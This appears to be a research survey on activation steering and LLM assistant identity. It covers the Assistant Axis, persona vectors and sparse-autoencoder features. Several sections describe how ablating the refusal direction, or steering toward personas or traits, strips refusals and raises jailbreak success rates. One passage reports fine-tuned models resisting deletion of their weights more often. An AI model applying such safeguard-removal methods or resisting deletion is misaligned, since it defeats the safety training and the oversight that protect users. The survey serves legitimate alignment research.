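# Whether a Language Model's Trained Identity Survives Activation Steering

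## What a trained assistant identity is and how activation steering acts on it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word fragment) is, given the text so far. Chat assistants are language models that have been trained further to behave in a consistent way. They introduce themselves as an AI, refuse some requests and favour certain values. Activation steering changes that behaviour by altering the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it produces text, without rewriting the prompt or retraining the network. Some edits make a model flatter its user or give itself a human name, and others stop it from refusing requests. How much of the trained character remains depends a good deal on what counts as that character and on how strongly the model was steered.

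### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train these models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, code, news and forum threads. Doing this well requires some model of the people in the text. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and believes. By the end of pretraining, the network can continue text in the voice of many such characters, or personas.

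A base model, which is a network that has only been pretrained, makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

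Post-training is everything developers do next to turn the predictor into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format from example conversations. Preference fine-tuning pushes the model toward responses that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Developers also use these methods for character training, which aims to shape the manner, personality and values of the responses. Lambert notes that there is little public research on character training, although the leading companies all rely on it.

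Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from those the model learned in pretraining. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they leave open whether the network has any agency outside that persona. If the account is even roughly right, the other personas remain in the network, and intervening on its activations might elicit them.

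Some evidence suggests that the assistant is special among these personas, not just the most frequent one. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries as 22 different characters, and the unmodified assistant was then asked whether it had written them. The probability of a "me" answer was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. Across the 22 characters, this probability fell as the distance between a character's average activations and the assistant's grew (a correlation of −0.88). When the model judged authorship in the role of a dragon or of Shakespeare, its answers tracked how much less uncertain it was about a text in that role than as the assistant. The assistant was a better baseline for this comparison than any other character G. tried. This evidence is correlational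 and comes from one model, but it fits the view that the assistant is a default from which other personas depart.

### Three things that "identity" can mean

The word "identity" covers at least three dispositions that researchers measure with different tests: how the model describes itself, what it refuses, and what it prefers or judges to be right.

Self-description is the easiest to elicit. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) assigned models 50 job-like roles and asked them questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" A second model classified the speaker in each answer as the assistant, a human, some other nonhuman entity, or a mystical voice. Without steering, the models usually took on the job but kept the assistant identity. For example, when prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B still said its name was Qwen and its maker was Tongyi Lab.

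Answers like these change with the framing of the question even without steering. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model described itself in three mutually inconsistent ways depending on how the request was framed. AI vocabulary appeared in 1 of 25 diary entries the model wrote as itself and in 12 of 25 it wrote as a fictional AI. A steering experiment therefore has to hold the framing fixed, or changes caused by the framing will be mistaken for effects of steering.

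A model's description of itself can affect its choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements identifying "I" with the weight file, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. They filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement. Models that had learned "you are your weight file" nonetheless rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the fine-tuned models became more willing to accept changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so they had not become more self-protective in general.

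Refusal is a behavior, so experimenters measure it by sending the model requests, usually a harmful set and a harmless set, and having a judge (a person or another model) record whether each response declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a response judged unsafe. A low refusal rate on harmful requests does not always mean a high attack success rate, because the model may answer without refusing and still give harmless advice.

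Moral judgement and preference also need their own questions, in which the model reads about an act and approves or disapproves of it, or picks between options. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measures both refusal and judgement in the same models, which few studies do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a continuation of that work, also distinguishes judging an act wrong from declining to do it when there is an incentive. The post-training recipe affects whether the model acts against its own judgement.

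Tone is different from all of these. Lambert reproduces answers to "Where can I buy steroids?" from versions of Llama 3.1 8B that researchers had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic. The answers differ greatly in tone, but all of them are refusals.

### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B). For each token the network keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. With h for the vector entering a layer, and leaving out a normalisation step, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update as:

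h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes the current token's vector. Each part only adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. An edit at layer 20 stays in the stream through all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

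Steering relies on an empirical regularity: many concepts correspond to directions in this space. Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for representing words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". To find the direction for a trait, researchers commonly take a difference in means. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

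v = (mean of h with the trait) − (mean of h without it)

Whatever the two groups share, such as grammar or the general topic, should cancel. What remains is a steering vector.

Persona vectors apply this recipe to character traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Lambert describes it, as do Izawa and colleagues. It starts with a trait's name and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model then answers 20 questions under every prompt, giving 200 responses. The researchers average the activations over each response's tokens, take the difference between the two groups of responses at each layer, and keep the difference from the layer where steering works best. Following the original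 study, Izawa and colleagues steer most traits at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The resulting vectors can adjust a trait by degrees, at least over a moderate range. Lambert reports a study that built ten such vectors, one for each pole of the Big Five personality dimensions. For nine of them, the measured personality score rose almost linearly with the steering coefficient (R² above 0.94). The same arithmetic can contrast whole characters instead of traits. Lu and colleagues use it to obtain their Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant.

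Researchers name a vector after the contrast they meant to capture, but it can also encode other features of the training data. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, and computed the vector from a difference between averages. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction (1 would mean that the two were parallel), and its steering score dropped by 46%. A "persona" vector computed from carelessly chosen data may therefore encode a subject or a writing style as well as the character. To reduce this problem, they project the vector onto directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. With this method, the steering score dropped by only 12% on the same skewed data.

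Sparse autoencoders offer another source of directions, one that needs no contrast chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature, or latent, with nearly all f values at zero for any given token. Many latents seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steer with a latent by adding a scaled copy of its direction d at every generated token. They warn that the automatically generated labels are unreliable for many latents, so it is worth checking how a latent labelled "deception" actually affects the output. Marks and colleagues point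 out that SAEs trained on a base model typically still work on its post-trained version. This would be expected if post-training reuses the network's existing concepts instead of building new ones.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Most steering experiments use one of two operations. Addition moves the activation along a direction v of length 1 by an amount α:

h → h + αv

Positive α strengthens the trait and negative α weakens it. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction r, also of length 1:

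h → h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. The formula subtracts exactly that much.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let h = (2, 5) and let the direction r be (1, 0). Adding with α = −3 gives (2 − 3, 5) = (−1, 5). For ablation, h·r is 2, so the result is (2, 5) − 2(1, 0) = (0, 5). For another activation, (7, 5), addition with the same α gives (4, 5), while ablation again gives (0, 5). Addition shifts both activations equally and preserves the difference between them. Ablation sets the first coordinate to 0 in both, so later layers can't use it to distinguish the inputs. The best-known use of ablation is on the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

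Ablation sets the coordinate to zero. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue that there is no justification for treating zero as the absence of the concept, because typical activations are often far from the origin. If ordinary harmless text in the toy case had a first coordinate of about 4, ablation would move the activation to a value the network rarely produces. Their correction replaces the component with its average over examples without the behaviour, which gives (4, 5). On a recurrent model from the RWKV family, plain ablation of the refusal direction produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected version produced fluent compliance with a harmful request.

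### Strength, and text that falls apart

The coefficient α means little on its own. The vector (2, 5) has a length of about 5.4, so a shift of 3 is more than half its length, but the same shift is under 6% of the length of (20, 50). Activation lengths vary between layers and between models, so Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of each token's own activation length, and Lu and colleagues scale to the average length at the layer they steer. Other groups multiply the raw difference vector, whose length already varies from trait to trait. An α of 2.5 can therefore be a very different intervention from one study to another. McKenzie and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating the strength to its effect. For each latent, they look for the strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer averages 30 points out of 100.

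Steering at low strength tends to have little effect. Lambert describes a model steered with an "evil" vector as slightly less ethical but mostly helpful at α = 0.5, suggesting manipulation at 1.5, and producing extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. At high enough strengths, the text breaks down into repetition or gibberish.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) traced this curve until the model's output became incoherent. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure computer code, took the average change in activations as a steering vector, and added it to the original model. The share of responses that were both harmful and reasonably coherent rose from 0.32% at α = 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and to zero at 5. The drop to zero reflected a loss of coherence rather than a recovery of the safety training. Mean coherence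 had fallen from 94 out of 100 to 4, and only 4 of 313 responses passed the coherence threshold.

When the subject is identity, the same breakdown can mislead in the opposite direction, because gibberish contains neither "I am an AI language model" nor a refusal. A test that counts such statements will record a lost identity when the model has lost the ability to write a sentence. Researchers can avoid this error by scoring coherence separately and setting aside the outputs that fail. Xenos and colleagues report steering effects only where fluency and relevance to the prompt both exceed 85%. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) finds that the target behaviour increases with the coefficient while fluency drops, and it marks off the results below a fluency cutoff.

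Standard benchmarks can miss damage that is obvious from reading the output. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, moved by no more than half a percentage point for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the prose had already broken down. The size of the change in the activations is not a reliable guide to the output either. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares two interventions that changed the length and angle of the activations almost identically, yet one led the model to write filler about strategy and the other led it to produce placeholder text.

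How incoherent a steered model's text becomes depends at least partly on where one intervenes. Izawa and colleagues traced persona expression in two models to three attention heads in each (a head is one of the parallel units inside an attention layer). Steering only those heads produced the trait with much less damage to the text than steering the whole residual stream. Steering can therefore change a model's character without making its text incoherent, so when both happen together, the incoherence should not count as evidence about the character.

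### What would count as survival

Claims that an identity persists conflate several different outcomes. One is that the identity holds under steering, meaning that the activations change but the behaviour doesn't. This is informative only if the steering was strong enough to change something else, since any identity holds when the steering is too weak to affect anything.

Another outcome is steering resistance, in which the behaviour is disrupted and then returns while the steering is still on. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while boosting a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off to say it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible account of probability. This example shows the model returning to its task, but not whether a displaced character would return in the same way, since a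 model could resume the topic in another character's voice.

The identity may also return once steering stops. A fresh conversation without the vector runs exactly as it did before, because steering doesn't change the weights. If the same conversation continues, the steered text stays in the context and can influence later replies. Lu and colleagues measured how assistant-like the activations were at each turn of unsteered chats. The content of the latest user message predicted this measure well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted its change from the previous turn poorly (R² of 0.10). They conclude that how assistant-like the activations are depends mainly on the newest message. If that also holds after steering, a plain request might be enough to bring the assistant back once the vector is removed, though text written under steering could still make that less likely.

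All of these outcomes can differ between dispositions in the same model. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B, the refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while the moral-judgement score barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. Someone testing only refusals would have concluded that the identity was gone. The stable moral-judgement score is weaker evidence that post-training is durable than it appears, because Reblitz-Richardson traces the underlying moral representations to pretraining, before the model became an assistant.

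## The Assistant Axis and what happens when a model is pushed away from it

Researchers have tested self-description more directly than any other part of a trained identity, by pushing a model away from its default persona and asking who it is. Lu and colleagues did this with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first mapped hundreds of other characters in each model's activations and located the default assistant among them. The way they built the axis limits what a push along it can show.

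### From 275 characters to one direction

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from the ordinary (gamer, editor, consultant) to the strange (oracle, ghost, hive). Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation. The researchers then prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses per role and 330,000 per model.

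Many of these responses are out of character. A model told to be a ghost, for example, may reply that it is an AI and can't be one. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the responses. A response was "fully role-playing" if it never mentioned being an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if the speaker still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The rest were refusals or failures to take on the role. Lu and colleagues dropped any category in which a role had fewer than ten responses. They computed separate vectors for the two kinds of role-play, so one role could have both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. Each vector is the middle-layer residual stream averaged over all the tokens in that category's responses for the role. This gave each model between 377 and 463 role vectors.

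The same procedure produced a vector for the default assistant. The models answered the 240 questions once with no system prompt and four times with bland prompts such as "Respond as yourself", and the default vector is the average over those 1,200 responses.

The axis is then another difference in means:

a = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

The position of an activation h on the axis is the dot product h·a, where a is scaled to length 1. A high value means the model's state is similar to its default state, and a low value means it is similar to the model's average state during role-play.

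This definition guarantees that the assistant lies toward one end of the axis, so we learn nothing from finding it there. An analysis that left the assistant out provides more interesting evidence.

### Where the default assistant lies

Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors alone. This finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It took 4 components to cover 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

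In all three models, the first component runs from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The models use different coordinates, so their directions can't be compared directly, but how strongly each role loads on a component can be. For the first component, these loadings correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. Agreement drops quickly after that. In Qwen and Llama, the second component looks like a contrast between collective beings (swarm, hive) and individuals (teenager, procrastinator), with a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's second component correlates with theirs at less than 0.61. The third component is different in each model.

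The researchers projected the default assistant into this space only after constructing the space. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, the assistant lay within 0.03 of one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The analysis did not force this result. The largest difference between the characters a model plays seems to be roughly how much each resembles the assistant.

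How general this is depends on the list of roles. A list with many ghosts and bards as well as many consultants will tend to produce a component that separates the two groups. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 75 social roles graded from micro to macro and finds a direction of social scale. Lu and colleagues also found that the first component did not clearly pick out assistant-like personas in Llama 3.1 70B, although it did in the later Llama 3.3 70B. They therefore recommend using the difference in means instead of the first component. In their three main models, the two directions are close but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

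The persona components also accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations in 18,777 replies to ordinary chat messages. The rest presumably reflects content and syntax, but some of it could also reflect the assistant's character.

### The axis before post-training

If post-training created the assistant from nothing, the axis should mean little in a base model. Lu and colleagues checked this in two ways.

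For Gemma 2 27B, the researchers fed the post-trained model's role-play responses through the base model and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the post-trained model, and the default assistant's responses again fell at one end of the first component. Because the base model only processed these responses and did not generate them, the result shows that it already distinguishes assistant-like text from bard-like text, but not that it has an assistant persona ready to use.

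For a second, causal check, the researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. Base models don't take turns in a conversation, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Pushing toward the assistant end produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist, consultant or other supportive professional, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

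Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and picks up further associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The first claim looks well supported, at least for these two model families, and fits the account by Marks and colleagues in which post-training selects one of the model's existing personas. The second has less support, because none of the judge's labels for a speaker's purpose covers being an AI, and the judge would have labelled such a completion "other". The researchers chose the labels after summarising the completions, which suggests that AI speakers were rare, but the published categories can't show whether steering made them more common.

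Other work also finds persona directions before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four personas at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The vectors appeared early in pretraining and stayed stable for the rest of it.

If this picture is right, the assistant's helpful, professional manner draws heavily on human text, while the statement "I am Qwen, a language model" was added later. One might then expect steering to remove the statement more easily than the manner.

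### What role-played characters keep

A single axis measures only how far a persona is from the assistant, so it can't show whether a model playing a pirate has replaced the assistant persona or only added a role on top of it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) approached this question in *Many Are My Names* with sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into separate features.

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma-3-4B-IT and compared three settings. In one, the default assistant replied to emotional messages from a user. In another, the model replied to such messages as one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or Poppy, a dog. In the third, the model wrote a story whose characters expressed the emotions. They looked for features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I", where information about the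 speaker should collect. They discarded features that were rare, that didn't distinguish the settings, or that depended on the prompt's exact wording. This cut the candidates from tens of thousands to 108 at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a late one. They then steered with each remaining feature to see its effect.

Fifteen of the features brought out some aspect of the assistant when the researchers amplified them. One makes the speaker validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four characters, including the dog. An early feature for being an artificial construct or language model was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the character. Even a narrow late feature for "Gemma, a language model made by Google" was active in 11% to 67.7%. In the stories, nearly all the features for assistant traits and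 identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep a core of the assistant and add to it, whereas story characters lack that core. They confirmed the main claims on Llama-3.1-8B.

The personas add their own vocabulary and tone, along with a state that the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature of this mode fired in 4.3% of assistant samples, at least 97.5% of samples for Jamy, Poppy and the robot, and 45% of samples for Jane, whose style is closest to the assistant's. Suppressing the feature made the model sound like an assistant doing an impression, and boosting it made the prose vivid and literary. The researchers also built their own version of an assistant-to-persona axis, and steering with features of this kind moved the activations along it.

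This suggests that some of the distance along the Assistant Axis may measure how immersed the model is in a performance, and that the assistant's own features could remain active as that distance grows. The evidence is limited because the models are small, the responses are 50 tokens long, and a feature can fire without influencing the text much. Danilov and colleagues also assigned their characters by prompt, so they did not check whether the assistant's features remain active under a strong push along the axis.

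*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a direction on the assistant's choices between tasks, then steered with it while the model played six other personas. Across the range of steering strengths, the average probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95. The personas evidently share some of the mechanisms the assistant uses to choose, but not its values, since the same direction appeared to make an evil persona more evil on open-ended prompts.

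### Asking a steered model who it is

For the main steering test, Lu and colleagues used the 50 job-like roles that unsteered models usually accept without giving up the assistant identity. These roles lie closest to the assistant end of the axis and leave plenty of room for steering to change the answers. The researchers tested each role with four system prompts and five questions, including "Are you a large language model?" They subtracted a multiple of the axis from the residual stream at every token in a middle layer, then had the answers sorted by speaker as before.

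Qwen kept its own name when it played the debugger without steering. With a moderate push away from the assistant, it began its answer to "What is your name?" with "Hello, I'm Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer", and then claimed over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, it answered as C-17 and said, "I pray to the god of the code".

The trained self-description gave way in all three models, but what replaced it varied.

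| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job prompt, no steering | Usually an AI, sometimes with a stage name such as "Dr. Lex" | Consistently an AI | Often a human already, but admits to role-playing when asked |
| Steered away from the assistant | Mostly nonhuman speakers, few humans | Mostly humans with invented pasts | Humans and nonhumans in about equal numbers |
| Steered further | Mystical, theatrical prose | Human backstories, then mystical prose at the extreme | Mystical, theatrical prose |

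The direction away from the assistant points toward an average over hundreds of roles, and a small push along it mostly makes the model accept whichever role the prompt has offered. These results from Lu and colleagues therefore don't suggest that a particular second character is hidden behind the assistant. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the work that the mystical voice may be a behaviour common to the extreme end of "average role-playing".

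How much identity loss to count depends on how the answers were labeled. Incoherent answers had their own label, so the shift is not just a by-product of incoherence. But the "nonhuman" label could include a speaker that called itself a program and a machine, as long as it never mentioned being an AI. The mystical label also covered metaphors that the labeling rules describe as possibly "a poetic way of describing an AI model". Such answers drop the model's name and maker but keep some notion of being a machine. Other cases are clearer, such as when Llama, playing an engineer under steering, flatly denied being a large language model when asked.

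A steered model can keep some of the assistant's manner even when it gives a different name. When unsteered Qwen is given the role of a secretary and asked its name, it identifies itself as a model from Tongyi Lab and asks how it can assist. Under steering, it calls itself Evelyn Carter but still ends with "How may I assist you this day?" This is one selected example, not a measurement, but it is what we would expect if the helpful professional came from pretraining and the AI label came later.

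Steering a model away from the assistant end of the axis changes its claimed identity as well as its style, although nobody has cleanly separated the two. There is some evidence that the axis captures style. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis again from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and estimated which words it makes the model more likely to produce. At the assistant end they found nouns related to assistance, and the top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages. At the other end, they found mostly Chinese literary terms. A shift from practical to literary writing would also explain why hard steering produces mystical prose. It would not explain Alex Carter, whose introduction is as plain as any assistant's but is false about what is speaking.

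The test is also limited because every prompt assigned a role. A model that called itself Alex Carter, for example, had been both steered and told to be a debugger. The experiment doesn't show how often the same steering would stop the model from identifying as Qwen if nothing in the context suggested another identity.

### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Losing the assistant's name would matter less if the model remained harmless. Lu and colleagues examined, without steering, whether a model's position on the axis was related to its harmfulness. They combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and measured where each opening response fell on the axis. They then followed each opening with a harmful request, such as one for ransomware tactics, and repeated this with 440 different requests per opening.

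The further the opening response was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer on the next turn. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, which means that position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in harmfulness in a linear fit.

Harm also depends partly on which character the model adopts. The angel and the demon lie at about the same distance from the assistant, yet the demon gives harmful answers more often. Distance measures how far the model has moved from its default, but not whether the move was morally good or bad. Responses close to the assistant end very rarely led to harm, while responses far from it only sometimes did. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that moving away from the assistant makes harmful traits possible, which seems about right.

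The correlation doesn't show whether the position itself causes any of the harm, because the prompt that makes the model a demon also moves it along the axis. Steering can test this because it changes the position without changing the prompt. When Lu and colleagues steered away from the assistant during jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, harmful answers increased only slightly. However, those jailbreaks mostly succeeded without steering, so there was limited room for an increase.

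Yoo and colleagues had more room to measure an effect of steering. They used a jailbreak that tells the model to play an unscrupulous character, translated it into nine languages, and got clear assistance with a harmful request in 51.1% of cases before steering. Steering away from the assistant raised this to 57.7%. The effect is real but fairly small, considering that the same kind of intervention can make a model give itself a human name and a career.

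### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model into a particular region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. They base this on the steering results and on conversations in which models drifted along the axis without steering, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its nature.

I think the evidence that steering can override training is reasonably good for how a model describes itself, but much weaker for whether it behaves harmlessly. In three model families, steering along one direction and assigning a job title were together enough to replace the trained answer to "Who are you?" However, some personas far from the assistant still avoid harmful answers, and steering away from the assistant makes a jailbreak only slightly more effective.

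"Loose" also needs something to compare with, or it only describes an impression of the results. Any disposition will give way to a large enough push, and steering along a direction built to separate the assistant from role-play should produce role-play. That result confirms the researchers' reading of the direction more than it measures the strength of the training. A fairer test would measure how hard one has to push to dislodge other trained habits, such as answering in the user's language or following a requested format, and check whether the assistant identity gives way with a smaller push.

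The axis may also miss part of the identity. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single direction captures the whole assistant. They expect some of it to be represented nonlinearly, and some to be stored in the weights without appearing as a direction in the activations. The features that Danilov and colleagues found in role-played characters make this concern more concrete. A model could be far from the assistant end of the axis and claim to be a janitor, yet still use much of the assistant's internal processing. If so, its position on the axis would overstate how far it had moved from its trained character.

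### Newer models and other languages

The three models that Lu and colleagues tested are all dense, so every token passes through the whole network. Many current systems instead use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. None of the three was a frontier model even in January 2026, and none ran in a reasoning mode, since the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of text before it answers, and steering would act on all of it. That might give the model more chances to recover its usual self-description, or more text in which to develop a false one.

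The closest thing to a replication, by Yoo and colleagues, does not settle this, because it uses the same three models and reports mainly on Qwen3-32B. It does show that the method for constructing the axis gives stable results. With only 30 roles and 50 questions, their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own runs (0.969).

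The axis is much less uniform across languages. Cosine similarity with the English version averaged 0.743 over the other 30 languages, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains only some of the gap, since two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. In languages with less web text, the axis tends to differ more from the English one, and the default assistant tends to lie closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller shift might be enough to push the model into a full role in these languages.

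They also report that the model fully played its assigned roles in 82.4% of responses in well-resourced languages but only 37.9% in poorly resourced ones. One might expect the opposite if the model's default state in poorly resourced languages were closer to role-play. The axis may also reflect how fluently the model handles the language, in which case a low position would not always mean a weak assistant identity.

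Chinese is an exception. Although it has plenty of web text, its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 with the English one, and the gap between the assistant and the role-played characters is the widest of all 31 languages. Yoo and colleagues wonder whether Qwen's Chinese assistant includes an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, but they would need the training data to find out. A multilingual model may have several overlapping assistant identities, so a result about how easily steering dislodges the English one may not hold in other languages.

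The available evidence for frontier models is behavioural. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in 23 such models from ten organisations over long coding sessions. Some drifted strongly and others hardly at all, and both groups included reasoning models. The drift appeared mainly in behaviour sensitive to identity and register. This is a little surprising, because coding was one of the topics that kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the assistant persona. But these sessions were far longer and more autonomous than ordinary coding chats. The models were also continuing transcripts they had not produced themselves, so how far each would drift over its own work remains untested.

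## How steering toward a personality trait changes safety behaviour

Steering a model away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis greatly changed its claimed identity but changed its harmfulness only slightly. Steering toward an ordinary personality trait can weaken refusal much more, even when most developers would want that trait in an assistant.

### How a harmless trait can weaken refusal

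A vector meant for one trait usually overlaps a little with other directions, including the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests. Let r be the refusal direction and v the trait vector, both of length 1. Steering changes how far the activation extends along r:

(h + αv)·r = h·r + α(v·r)

If v·r is negative, steering toward the trait lowers the refusal component by a fixed amount, whatever the request.

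In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, the first coordinate measures refusal, along r = (1, 0), and the second measures a personality trait. The model refuses only when the refusal coordinate is above 2.5, and a harmful request produces h = (3, 4). The trait vector v = (−0.28, 0.96) has length 1 and points mostly along the trait coordinate. Adding it with α = 2 gives (2.44, 5.92), which raises the trait coordinate by 1.92 but lowers the refusal coordinate from 3 to 2.44. The model now complies, even though the steering was meant to change only the trait. Subtracting the same vector with α = 2 would raise the refusal coordinate to 3.56 and make the model more cautious.

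In real models, trait vectors overlap only slightly with the refusal direction. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine similarity between −0.10 and −0.22, depending on the layer, between refusal and a conscientiousness vector in Llama-3.1-8B. But they steer at eight consecutive layers, and the residual stream adds up each layer's changes, so small shifts can accumulate. Summing their published values for conscientiousness and agreeableness over those layers gives a shift of about −2.6 along the refusal direction. This rough estimate assumes that the refusal direction barely changes between layers and that the network cancels none of the shift. The average gap between harmful and harmless requests is the length of the unscaled refusal direction, which is 2.5 at layer 8 and 7.7 at layer 24, so the shift could be a large part of that gap.

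### The same 25 personalities, prompted and steered

Li, Yang and colleagues wrote 25 personas using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten personas set one trait high or low and leave the rest moderate, and ten more combine traits. Four represent narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and a mixture of the three, and the last is neutral.

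The researchers gave the models each persona in three ways. A system prompt described the personality in about 50 words. A few-shot version added five harmless sample dialogues in character. The third method, steering, used a vector for each trait, computed from 200 sentence pairs that matched in length, topic and syntax but expressed opposite poles of the trait. They scaled every vector to length 1, reversed it for the low pole, and summed the vectors when a persona had several traits.

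Each model then answered about 380 harmful requests in eight domains, from medical advice to violence, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers safe or unsafe. A condition is one persona, given in one way, in one domain. Each prompted condition was run three times. The four models together had 5,568 judged conditions. Llama Guard's labels matched the majority label of three automated judges on 90.5% of a 1,500-response sample.

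| Attack success rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 0.033 | 0.107 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Persona in system prompt, mean | 0.173 | 0.316 | 0.252 | 0.289 |
| Persona with sample dialogues, mean | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.225 | 0.230 |
| Persona by steering, mean | 0.618 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.035 |
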